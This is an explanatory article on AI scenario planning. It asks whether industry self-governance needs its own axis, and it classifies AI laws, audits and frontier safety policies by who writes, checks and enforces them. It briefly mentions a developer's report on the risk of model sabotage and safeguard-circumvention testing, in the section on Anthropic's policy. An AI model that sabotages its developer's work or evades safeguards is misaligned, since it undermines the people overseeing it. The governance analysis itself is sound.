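# Industry self-governance as a separate axis in AI scenarios

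## What a scenario axis is and why industry rules might need one

Scenario planning is a method for making decisions when nobody can confidently predict the future. Planners describe several ways the world might look at a later date, then ask how each plan they are considering would fare in each. Defence planners, oil companies and climate scientists have long used this method, and since about 2023 governments and think tanks have applied it to artificial intelligence.

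Each of these accounts is a scenario. In the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a set of five written for British policymakers, a scenario is a structured story about one plausible future, built from evidence and expert judgement. A forecaster might put a 30 per cent chance on some country licensing AI models by 2030, whereas a scenario writer describes one world with the licence and another without it, and does not say how likely either is. The Government Office for Science did not assign likelihoods to its scenarios. Neither did the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, which considered doing so but decided that policymakers would gain more from studying the decisions that lead to each outcome. AI is also hard to forecast. In a Forecasting Research Institute tournament on existential risks, specialists and experienced forecasters debated for months,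 but their estimates on AI did not converge.

A scenario therefore cannot turn out wrong in the way a forecast can. It is useful for what a planner notices while working through it, and that depends a good deal on which differences between worlds the writer chose to include.

### Axes, poles and the four worlds

A scenario axis is an uncertain factor whose possible values distinguish one scenario from another. The two extremes of the factor are its poles. For example, two of the axes from the Government Office for Science are capability and global cooperation. At the low pole of capability, AI systems in 2030 automate many digital tasks but struggle with long, open-ended ones. At the high pole, they outperform experts in nearly all cognitive work. Global cooperation runs from an arms race to a world where nations still compete but agree on shared standards. Combining the poles of the two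 axes gives four worlds: highly capable AI with rivalry, highly capable AI with shared standards, slower progress with rivalry, and slower progress with shared standards. The poles mark the limits of what the writers find plausible, so even at the low pole of capability, AI systems are substantially better than those of 2026.

Each additional axis with two poles doubles the number of possible worlds. The Government Office for Science began its first set, in 2023, with five axes, which gave 32 combinations. Its team removed the incoherent ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the final five. The Centre for Future Generations started with nine yes-or-no factors, which gave 512 combinations, and ended with five scenarios of two endings each. Because the number grows so quickly, writers have good reason to combine related factors into one axis. "Strength of governance" is one such axis, running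 from lax rules to strict ones. It works well as long as all the rules come from the same kind of source, or from sources whose rules tighten and loosen together.

### Who makes rules for AI

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models. The Government Office for Science includes OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI in the United States, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot in China. Some of the rules frontier developers work under are state governance, meaning rules on AI that a public authority makes and can enforce, such as the European Union's AI Act.

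AI developers also set rules for themselves, singly or jointly, which is called industry self-governance. A frontier safety policy, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, is a published document in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. For example, if tests show that a model can give real help to someone building a weapon, the policy might require certain safeguards before the company goes further. Companies also make voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law requires them to make, such as a promise to let outsiders test a model before release. Since 2023, several frontier developers have worked jointly by sharing safety information and practices through an association called the Frontier Model Forum.

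Other private parties can put pressure on a developer from outside. An insurer can refuse cover, an investor can withhold money, and a large customer can ask for proof of testing before it signs a contract. External auditors are private organisations that check a developer's models or procedures against some standard. Their independence is disputed, because an auditor may depend on fees from the company it examines. Schiff (2026), in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, reports complaints that some auditors work in practice as consultants. Private governance consists of industry self-governance and the demands of insurers, investors, customers and private auditors.

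Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts on 24 AI risks over three rounds and asked, among other things, who is responsible for dealing with each risk. The experts assigned most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governance actors such as governments, regulators and standards bodies. Their answers cover who should act and who is able to, but not whether one group would keep acting if the other stopped, which a scenario writer needs to know.

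### Two different worlds at the same midpoint

If each of the two kinds of governance can be weak or strong, there are four possible scenarios, and a single axis of governance strength gives each one a score.

| | Private governance weak | Private governance strong |
|---|---|---|
| State governance weak | Each developer decides case by case, and nobody outside can hold it to anything. Score: low | Developers set the rules; auditors, insurers and investors hold them to those rules. Score: middle |
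| State governance strong | Legislators set the rules and regulators enforce them; developers do what the law requires and no more. Score: middle | Public and private rules both bind, and each can catch what the other misses. Score: high |

The strength of state governance, *s*, and the strength of private governance, *p*, each range from 0 to 1. In the two mixed worlds, (1, 0) and (0, 1), one kind of governance is strong and the other weak. Averaging *s* and *p* puts both worlds at the midpoint, 0.5. They would also tie if each world were scored by its stronger kind of governance, at 1, or by its weaker kind, at 0, because any formula that treats *s* and *p* alike gives the same result when their values are swapped. Weighting them differently would break the tie, but the weight would be a judgement about how much a company's rule is worth compared with a law, hidden inside a number where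 readers could not dispute it.

Different people hold power in the two mixed worlds. Where the state is strong, a legislature can change the rules and a court can interpret them, and they cover every developer in the jurisdiction, willing or not. Where private governance is strong, a company's board can rewrite its safety policy, and an association's rules cover only its members. An election threatens state rules far more directly than private ones, while a price war among developers is likely to threaten private rules more directly. A planner who reads only "medium governance" cannot tell whether to watch for elections or price wars.

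### Three tests for a new axis

Every axis loses many distinctions, so losing one doesn't prove that it deserves its own axis. A factor should pass three tests before a writer adds an axis for it, because doing so doubles the number of worlds.

A scenario axis must have an uncertain outcome. If everyone agrees on how strong private governance will be in 2030, it belongs among the background assumptions. This seems the easiest of the three tests for private governance to pass, because a company can change its own policy without a legislature's approval.

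The outcome must also change what a planner should do. The Centre for Future Generations used a similar test, "decision relevance", to draw up a first list of 25 factors. It asked whether a change in a factor would alter large choices, such as where billions in investment go or what AI safety researchers work on first. The answer can depend on the planner. When the UK's Department of Health and Social Care adapted the government scenarios for its own use, it assumed AI capability would be high instead of treating it as a variable, because its decisions depended on how the health system would deploy and govern AI. Private governance could change what an official does in a country that has no frontier developer of its own. If the rules that matter come from Washington or Brussels, the official's tools are diplomacy and trade talks. Rules made by the companies call instead for procurement contracts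 and a seat where the industry writes its standards, which need a different budget and different staff.

Lastly, the existing axes must not already determine where a scenario falls on the new one. The Centre for Future Generations cut its 25 factors to nine with a second filter, "causal independence", and the Government Office for Science likewise asks in its glossary that axes be independent of one another. Applied strictly, this would rule out nearly everything, since most things that matter about AI affect each other. Scenario teams are less strict in practice, as one change to the 2026 government scenarios shows. The earlier set had treated the loss of jobs to AI as part of a single axis for adoption. After reviewers commented, the team split the two so as not to confuse how widely people use AI with what it does to employment. The team says the two remain linked, since large job losses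 require wide adoption, though wide adoption need not bring large job losses. The split was still useful, because two of the five scenarios, Augmented Growth and Take-Off, both score 4 out of 5 for adoption but score 2 and 5 respectively for job losses. A workable standard is therefore whether the second factor can still vary enough to matter when the first is held fixed.

The main dispute about private governance is whether it passes this third test. Sceptics argue that companies restrain themselves when they fear a law and relax when the fear passes. If so, private governance would rise and fall with state pressure, and giving it a separate axis would count the same uncertainty twice.

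Political scientists call the threat in this argument the shadow of hierarchy. State governance as defined above, however, consists of rules that an authority has made and can enforce, which does not include threats. A government that has passed almost no laws may still frighten an industry into regulating itself. In that case private governance would depend entirely on the state, but a state axis scored by the laws in force would not capture the threat. The sceptic therefore has to show both that private governance closely follows state pressure and that the state axis in use measures that pressure.

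### How earlier scenario writers handled it

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* organises its scenarios along two axes. One is speed, from gradual progress to a rapid rise driven by AI that automates AI research. The other is concentration, from many competing developers to one dominant actor. The concentration axis measures how many actors hold power, but not what rules they follow. It also doesn't distinguish private power from other kinds. In one ending, Silicon Blackmail, a handful of firms control AI so completely that governments cannot challenge them. But under the Centre's definition, the "clear front-runner", one of the nine factors behind the scenarios, could be a private firm, a government project or an international consortium.

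The nine include one governance factor, a binding agreement on AI safety among at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the European Union and China. Self-governance was on the list of 25 but not among the nine, and only as a single event in which a leading company crosses a threshold in its own safety policy without the promised safeguards. The think tank set this aside as "upstream" of the other factors. It was unsure whether such a company would find a way to carry on regardless, and if the company did stop, most of the effect would come through changes to the field of competitors and the chance of a treaty. This reverses the sceptic's order of causes, since a failure of self-governance here helps bring about state action. One broken promise is also much narrower than the general level of private governance over several years.

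The six critical uncertainties in the Government Office for Science's scenarios are capability, distribution and model access, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation. None concerns the rules companies set for themselves. Governance enters mainly through global cooperation, at the high end of which nations agree on shared standards. The Office deliberately left out British policy because the scenarios exist to test it. Universal support for industry safety standards appears only as an example of a shock, an unexpected event that planners might rehearse.

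The omission shows in the Transformation Economy scenario, where two American companies hold nearly the whole market and security scores 4 out of 5 even though global cooperation has the lowest possible score. According to the narrative, this security comes from technical research, and suitable assurances usually accompany deployment. The US government also has various ways to influence the companies, but the text doesn't specify whether that influence or the companies' own rules produce the assurances. A planner therefore can't tell whether a new administration or a change of corporate strategy might make the assurances lapse.

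At least one team has treated company rules as a separate factor. In *Examining the Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022) listed corporate governance, meaning how far AI companies coordinate on safety standards, separately from international governance. Their 14 factors had 47 possible values between them, enough for more than 15 million combinations. That is too many for a planner to read, so the team surveyed experts and used a computational method to find four clusters in their answers. A writer working by hand with two or three axes has to be more selective about which factors to include.

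Schiff comes closest to the distinction in the table. His chapter sorts the debate over AI governance into five dimensions. One runs from minimal to robust monitoring and enforcement, and another runs from private leadership to shared control that includes governments, civil society and the public. He acknowledges that people often debate rigour and self-regulation as one subject, but he separates them. Two of his comparisons show why this is useful. In aviation, governments lead with substantial industry involvement, and enforcement is robust. In organic food, the private sector dominates, subject to minimum public standards, and enforcement is inconsistent, partly because producers can choose a favourable auditor.

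If state and private governance are both strong or both weak, neither side clearly leads, so a leadership scale alone cannot distinguish those two worlds. An enforcement scale can, but only the leadership scale can separate the mixed worlds, where one side is strong and the other weak. Schiff also warns that his dimensions are entangled, so some combinations are more likely than others. Both of his examples fit the sceptic's expectations, with firm enforcement where governments lead and patchy enforcement where industry does. The strongest evidence for a separate axis would be the combination missing from his examples, in which private bodies lead, the state stays in the background, and the rules still hold.

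## Drawing the line between private and state governance

Aviation and organic food are easy to place because each has an obvious leader, but AI rules are harder to classify. Since 2025, California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law under which a company writes its own safety rules and must follow them. Such a law could count as private governance, because the company chose the rules, or as state governance, because a public authority can punish the company for breaking them. A scenario writer has to decide which before measuring anything. Otherwise the writer may count the same law on one axis this year and on the other the next, and any pattern between the axes will partly reflect that inconsistency.

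### Three questions to ask of any rule

Researchers can classify an AI governance rule by asking who writes it, who checks whether developers comply, and who punishes breaches. If private bodies do all three, the rule is private governance, and if public authorities do all three, it is state governance. Any mixture is a hybrid. Typically, private bodies write the rule or check compliance, and a public authority backs it.

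The sale of new medicines in the United States is close to a pure state case. The Food and Drug Administration sets the conditions, its own staff review the evidence and inspect factories, and it can take a medicine off the market. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was close to a pure private case when it was first published in 2023. Anthropic wrote it and was responsible for checking it, and no public authority had a specific power to punish a breach. A rule can still count as private if nobody punishes breaches, though it will probably be weak, because the three questions of who writes a rule, who checks it and who punishes breaches only establish whose rule it is.

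Political scientists more often place rules on a continuum. *Legitimization of Private and Public Regulation* (Wolf, Collin and Coni-Zimmer, 2017) describes one on which the state's role shrinks as that of private actors grows. It runs from delegation, where the state hands a task to a private body but keeps a strong role, through co-regulation, where the two share authority, to self-regulation by private actors.

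The continuum shows degrees of state involvement well, but it gives each rule a single position, which can hide what the private body does. For example, an industry code that government inspectors enforce and a government code that private auditors enforce are both co-regulation. The first can fail if companies start writing lax rules, and the second if auditors stop checking carefully. Asking the three questions about each code shows this difference.

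Others have divided the subject in similar ways. A blueprint for US federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation separates setting standards, verifying compliance and giving the government visibility into what developers are doing (ARI, 2026). *AI Governance at the Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares proposals by who should have primary oversight, who receives delegated tasks, and whether the tools would work. Punishment is more useful than visibility for sorting rules between the two axes, because a government can watch developers closely without being able to stop them.

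### Seven instruments and their answers

Seven instruments cover most of the difficult cases. Three are the US state laws already mentioned: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315. Two more Californian laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, deal with AI auditors. The EU's Code of Practice sets out how developers of general-purpose AI can meet their duties under the AI Act. The last is the power of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to treat a broken public promise as deception.

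| Instrument | Who writes the rule? | Who checks compliance? | Who punishes a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Private: the developer, on topics the law lists | Mostly private: the developer, which reports on itself | State: the Attorney General |
| RAISE Act (New York), as amended | Private: the developer, on topics the law lists | Mostly private: the developer, which reports on itself | State: the Attorney General |
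| SB 315 (Illinois) | Private: the developer, on topics the law lists | Private: an auditor the developer hires, from 2028 | State: Illinois authorities |
| Code of Practice (EU) | Mixed: independent experts, at the European Commission's invitation | Mixed: the developer and the Commission's AI Office | State: the Commission, under the AI Act |
| SB 813 (California) | Mixed: auditors propose methods, an agency sets criteria for auditors | Private: an approved auditor, if a developer hires one | Nobody directly; a court may consider the audit |
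| AB 1405 (California), which binds auditors | State, drawing on professional standards | State: an agency, acting on reports of misconduct | State: removal from a register, referral to the Attorney General |
| FTC deception power (US) | Private: the developer makes the promise | Nobody routinely; the FTC can investigate | State: the FTC |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), signed in September 2025, requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework", the law's name for a frontier safety policy. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a violation. Suppose a company's framework promises that outside experts will test each new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, and the company releases a model without the test. Before the law took effect in January 2026, this would have been a broken promise.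 Now it also breaks California law, even though no legislator chose the test. A company that had never promised the test would not have committed the same breach.

New York's law is the same on all three points. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, all three US state laws require a framework, public reports on models, reports of serious incidents and disclosure statements. They differ in who checks the developers. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) noted in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written at the governor's request, that legislators in both New York and Illinois were considering yearly outside audits, but only Illinois went on to require them. The earlier laws generally leave developers to assess and disclose their own risks, according to the law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

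The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a developer with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require this to happen on its premises and may restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the authorities. Accounts differ on who enforces the Act. Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315*, a technology vendor's summary, names only the Attorney General and lists fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026) adds Illinois's emergency management agency. Both are public authorities, so the third answer is the same under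 either account.

The Illinois law lists ten topics that a developer's framework must cover, including how the developer sets danger thresholds and how it protects its models from theft. The auditor reports only on whether the developer has substantially complied with these duties. If a company sets a very high danger threshold and respects it, the auditor may have no breach to report. A company can also change its framework without official approval, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. ARI would have the federal government set minimum standards for an adequate framework, which would shift part of the rule-setting from developers to the state.

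The two laws California enacted in September 2026 are further from the usual pattern. SB 813 (final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026) requires a California agency to set criteria by 2028 for approving "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in AI risk. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods. Developers don't have to hire an auditor, and failing to meet a standard set under the law does not by itself make them liable. If someone sues a developer over harm from its AI, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

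*AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) regulates auditors, so the three questions apply to their conduct. From 2029, auditors must be on a public register to sell audits of compliance with Californian AI law. Anyone can report a registered auditor for misconduct, and the agency can investigate and remove the auditor from the register. All three answers are close to "state", although licensed accountants can satisfy the independence rules by following their existing professional standards, which include a code written by their own association. The register does little to show the public how developers behave. An auditor must report whether the company followed its internal safety rules, but has to give that report only to the company.

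SB 813 also shows why a writer should classify the text in force and date the classification. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the March 2025 version gave a developer immunity from lawsuits over harm if an approved private body had certified its model, so private certification would have determined whether a court could punish the developer at all. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) records that by May the bill instead offered a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which a claimant could try to rebut. The final law makes the audit one piece of evidence. Other instruments may change category by design. The Council on Foreign Relations describes a Google proposal for a body that would review models up to thirty days before release. Participation would be voluntary at first and later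 a condition of release in the United States.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and its legal force comes from the AI Act. The Act obliges providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and the Code offers one way to show that they have done so. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025 but remains subject to the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must demonstrate compliance on transparency and copyright by other means. The Commission can fine a provider that breaches its duties under the Act up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

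The FTC enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices, which covers promises likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. In 2011 Facebook settled FTC charges that it had deceived users about privacy, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the resulting order. An AI developer that falsely claims to test every model for dangerous capabilities might face a similar case. That case would be harder to win, since the FTC would have to show that the claim mattered to consumers, and probably few people choose a chatbot based on whether its developer runs such tests. The Illinois law applies more directly, since it forbids a large developer to make materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows its own framework, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

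Taken literally, the FTC's power makes nearly every public promise by a US developer a hybrid. Wolf and colleagues go further, arguing that public "shadowing" of private rules always exists because a government could, at least in theory, step in. If this were enough to make a rule a hybrid, no rule anywhere would count as private.

A writer can avoid this by counting a rule as state-backed only when a public authority has a specific power to punish breaches of it, or has used a general power against a promise of that kind. By this standard, safety promises are private until the FTC brings a case over one. Promises that a government only encourages, such as the voluntary White House Accord of 2026, also count as private, as does insurance whose terms rest on general liability law. The threat of future laws still matters, but as part of testing whether private governance moves independently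 of state governance.

### Where to count a hybrid

Six of the seven instruments are hybrids, so a writer with a state axis and a private axis has to decide which axis each belongs on. One option is to assign each hybrid according to who punishes a breach. This fits the enforcement half of the definition of state governance, and two researchers working separately should usually agree. Punishment also keeps a rule in force when the company would prefer to drop it. The drawback is that a law requiring companies to write down whatever they like would count as state governance, just as a detailed safety code would.

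A second choice is to split the score, with one third for each question. SB 315 would then be two thirds private and one third state. Splitting keeps the information about who writes and checks the rules, but the only reason for equal weights is convenience, and someone who thinks a rule without punishment is worthless would reject them.

Hybrids could also have their own axis. This would keep mixed cases off the two original axes and let the writer study whether hybrids behave more like private or state governance. But a third axis would double the number of scenarios again. It would also take in most of the recent AI laws, leaving the private axis with little besides promises that no law yet covers.

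Entering the same law on both the state and private governance axes can give false support to the sceptic's claim that private governance merely follows the state. Suppose a legislature passes a law like SB 315 and later repeals it, while developers keep the same policies throughout. Both scores will still rise when the law passes and fall when it is repealed.

A small model illustrates the size of the error. Let *S*, *P* and *H* be the strength of purely state rules, purely private rules and hybrids, and assume that they vary independently with equal variance. If hybrids count in full on both axes, the state score is *S* + *H* and the private score is *P* + *H*. The two scores have a correlation of 0.5, even though *S* and *P* are independent. Giving one third of *H* to the state score and two thirds to the private score lowers the correlation to about 0.18. It reaches zero only if each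 hybrid is assigned wholly to one axis or to neither. Independence is an unrealistic assumption, but the model shows how much correlation the method of counting hybrids can produce on its own.

The EU Code makes it especially easy to count one set of duties twice by mistake. Because companies sign the Code voluntarily, a writer might list it as industry self-governance and the AI Act as state governance.

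The opposite error is also possible. A company that had a safety policy in 2025 could publish the same document in 2026 as its framework under SB 53. If the writer moves the whole document from the private axis to the state axis, private governance appears to fall as state governance rises. Readers of the scores might conclude that laws drive out voluntary effort, even though the company's policy is unchanged.

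For a writer with two axes, the best default seems to be assigning hybrids by who punishes violations, provided the writer classifies single provisions instead of whole documents. The duty to have a framework and follow it goes on the state axis. A promise that the company could delete tomorrow without breaking the law stays on the private axis, because the company decides whether to keep it. Each provision then counts once. SB 813's voluntary audits go on the private axis for now, since nobody can punish a developer for declining one. Repeating the exercise without the hybrids would also be sensible. If the two axes move together under one method and separately under the other, the evidence does not settle whether private governance is independent.

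### When the auditor depends on the company

Private auditors will do the checking in Illinois and may do some of it in California, so the second answer depends on how independent they are. In a September 2026 paper, the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group in Washington, warned about capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the companies it oversees. It also warned about "regulatory moats", rules that protect established companies because newcomers cannot easily meet them. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports that the paper also found industry proposals aimed mostly at catastrophic risk, which may leave out harms to civil rights. Bogen, who co-wrote the paper, doubts that outside testers can change what companies do unless other tools support them.

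Auditors can be captured without being bribed. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that letting developers choose their own auditors creates a conflict of interest. An auditor known for finding faults may lose the next contract to a more lenient one. Illinois forbids developers to make the fee depend on the result and bars either side from having a financial interest in the other, but the developer still chooses whom to hire each year. California weakened one of its protections while drafting AB 1405. Earlier drafts barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, but the final law only bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job while they are taking part in the audit.

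Some laws are more likely than others to shield established companies from competition. Illinois requires audits only from developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so small competitors do not have to pay for them. The March 2025 version of SB 813 was riskier because a start-up that could not afford certification would have faced lawsuits from which a certified rival was immune. The enacted version does not grant this immunity, but it requires the groups that advise the agency on standards to include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. Established companies could use those seats to favour methods they already follow.

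Defenders of private involvement reply that developers know things regulators do not. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents several of the developers and so has an obvious interest in the argument, says that their internal teams have deep knowledge of their own systems and that outside assessors can complement these teams but not replace them. Supporters of stronger checks accept much of this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for auditors to have deep access to non-public information, but acknowledges that many safety details are legitimately confidential and need experts to interpret them. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, by Fathom, the organisation behind SB 813, argues that government cannot keep pace with the technology and that industry cannot be trusted to assess its own work.

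Developers' expertise is a good reason to let them help write the rules and explain their systems to auditors, but a much weaker reason to let them choose the auditors. Bommasani and colleagues, drawing on the history of consumer products and energy, similarly favour using industry's knowledge while verifying its safety claims independently. Governments could make verification independent by assigning auditors to companies or by employing the experts themselves. A scenario writer would therefore record who chooses and pays the auditor alongside the answer to the second question. In Illinois the developer does both. If auditors there begin to lose clients after critical reports, "the developer" would be a more accurate answer than "a private auditor".

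## Measuring how far company safety policies and promises bind

The private axis covers promises a company can withdraw without breaking a law, so counting them would be a poor measure of private governance. Two developers can publish nearly identical policies, and one may delay a model because of its policy while the other ignores its own. To score such promises, a writer has to know how the policies work and where a company can loosen them.

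Anthropic published the first frontier safety policy in September 2023. Another 11 companies had adopted similar policies by early 2026, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by GovAI, an AI governance research centre. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, has experts grade AI companies for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Of the nine developers in the index, five have published a policy, but four leading developers (DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral) have not.

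### How a frontier safety policy works

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, is one of the more detailed examples. It starts from capability thresholds, descriptions of dangerous things a model might be able to do. A model reaches one of these thresholds if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage.

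The company then tests whether its models have crossed the threshold, but the results are often unclear. Anthropic (2026) explained in February that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But this did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic then supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

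If a model crosses the weapons threshold, Anthropic promises under the policy to apply at least its "ASL-3" (AI Safety Level 3) protections. These include classifiers, programs that screen conversations for dangerous content, and rewards for outsiders who find ways around the screening. They also include security against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it processes information.

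At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then decide whether to proceed. They report their decision to the Board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its public mission. The Board and the Trust must approve the risk assessment if the case for proceeding depends heavily on the argument that competitors' models pose similar risks anyway.

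The same two officers propose changes to the policy, and the Board approves them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect, but nobody outside the company's structure can veto it. The company issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Some of the changes tightened the policy. For example, version 3.2 gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

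A company that wants to release a model can interpret an ambiguous test in its own favour or move the threshold, and both are easier than breaking its policy. Outsiders may find it hard to tell whether a threshold moved for good reasons. Anthropic's threshold for AI that does AI research is an example. Under the old policy, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, the company had to make an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks. In a 10 February entry in its public log of changes, Anthropic (2026) said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that ruling it out with confidence was becoming harder. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the threshold with a much higher one, AI that could compress two years of progress into one. As Williams and Freund point out, Anthropic no longer promises an affirmative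 case.

The company published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, so it did at least some of the work. It also reworded the new threshold in April and July, and admitted that the idea was hard to define. This record could reflect either an honest attempt to fix a badly drawn threshold or an attempt to escape an inconvenient one.

### Promises, compliance and cost

A writer can measure how far a policy binds by what the company promises, whether it keeps the promise, and whether keeping it has ever required the company to give anything up. Each measure is misleading alone. A vague promise is easy to keep, so a company with a perfect compliance record may have promised very little. A strict promise may never have required the company to give anything up. For instance, a pledge to withhold any model that could help build a biological weapon requires no sacrifice while the company's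 models are too weak to help.

The wording of a promise is the easiest of these to check, and one policy can contain promises of very different strength. Anthropic writes that it "will maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections, whatever competitors do. It describes the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of planned safety work, as public goals rather than hard commitments. For its most ambitious recommendations, it says only that it will strive to advance them across the industry.

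Compliance is harder to check because most of the evidence comes from the companies. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported four shortfalls. For example, it finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic judged that none of this made its models meaningfully less safe. Its remedy for the late tests included extending the interval between them from three months to six. The change may have been sensible, since the company said that rushing made the tests worse, but it also shows that a company can change a rule it has broken so that the same conduct complies.

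Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that in October the company completed a goal due in January 2027. It had built an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards and compared the results with what outsiders had found in its reward programmes. The goal was specific, but the Roadmap has the same limitation, because Anthropic set the goal and judged the result.

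### What outside studies found

Outsiders have systematically checked one set of promises, the eight voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from leading AI companies in 2023. These cover matters such as testing models before release and protecting their weights. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original text. The commitment on weight security, for instance, became three indicators: whether the company has cybersecurity practices for weights, whether it has a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limits access to staff who need it. They scored 16 companies on every indicator, using documents the companies had published by the end of 2024.

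The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came top with 83 per cent and Apple, which signed only in July 2024, came last with 13 per cent. The six companies that then belonged to the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, all at least 60 per cent. Membership might encourage companies to keep their promises, but large companies with safety teams may also be more likely to join and to publish.

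Companies scored poorly on the security of model weights, averaging 17 per cent. Eleven of the 16, including Meta, scored zero, and only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI scored higher. But a zero means the team found no adequate public evidence, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its defences to potential thieves. Some signatories also developed few models of their own, so the commitment hardly applied to them. The scores therefore measure how much companies disclosed about keeping their promises, which may differ from how well they kept them.

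A high score doesn't prove that the promise changed what a company did. A company that already tested its models before 2023 would get full marks for continuing. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did for each commitment after signing, partly so that outsiders can see whether the commitment made a difference.

The Future of Life Institute's index is more recent and covers more than promises. Seven outside experts graded the nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Each expert could choose how to weight the indicators within an area, and the Institute averaged their grades. The highest possible score is 4.3.

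| Company | Overall score | Grade for safety frameworks | Published policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | No |

For a scenario writer, the overall score is a poor measure of how far policies bind, because it also covers areas such as current harms and technical research. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud rank above xAI even though neither of the two has published a policy. The grade for safety frameworks also reflects more than the policies themselves, since reviewers gave those two companies some credit for having safety teams. The Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies report about themselves.

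The reviewers' comments are more useful here than the grades. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Some now make their restraint depend on what competitors do. Reviewers also complained that companies rarely express thresholds in numbers, which makes it hard for outsiders to argue that a company has crossed one. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted the report as suggesting that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

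*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI, from American medical device regulation to the voluntary commitments of frontier developers, and rates each against requirements drawn from political theory. Its accountability test, borrowed from the political scientist Mark Bovens, requires that outsiders can see what a company does, that a competent body can make the company explain itself, and that this body can impose consequences. Anthropic's published risk reports partly meet the first condition, and outside reviewers could help with the second. But no outside reviewer can penalise the company under its safety policy or stop it from rewriting that policy.

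Rost made the ratings alone and presents the patterns he found as hypotheses for others to test. He considers voluntary commitments the weakest institutional design of his six cases, but includes them because they are the mechanism in use for the most capable AI systems.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

The most important rewrite so far came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic released version 3.0 of its policy and removed its public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had included that commitment. The first version had stated more directly that the system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause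 dangerous AI development*.

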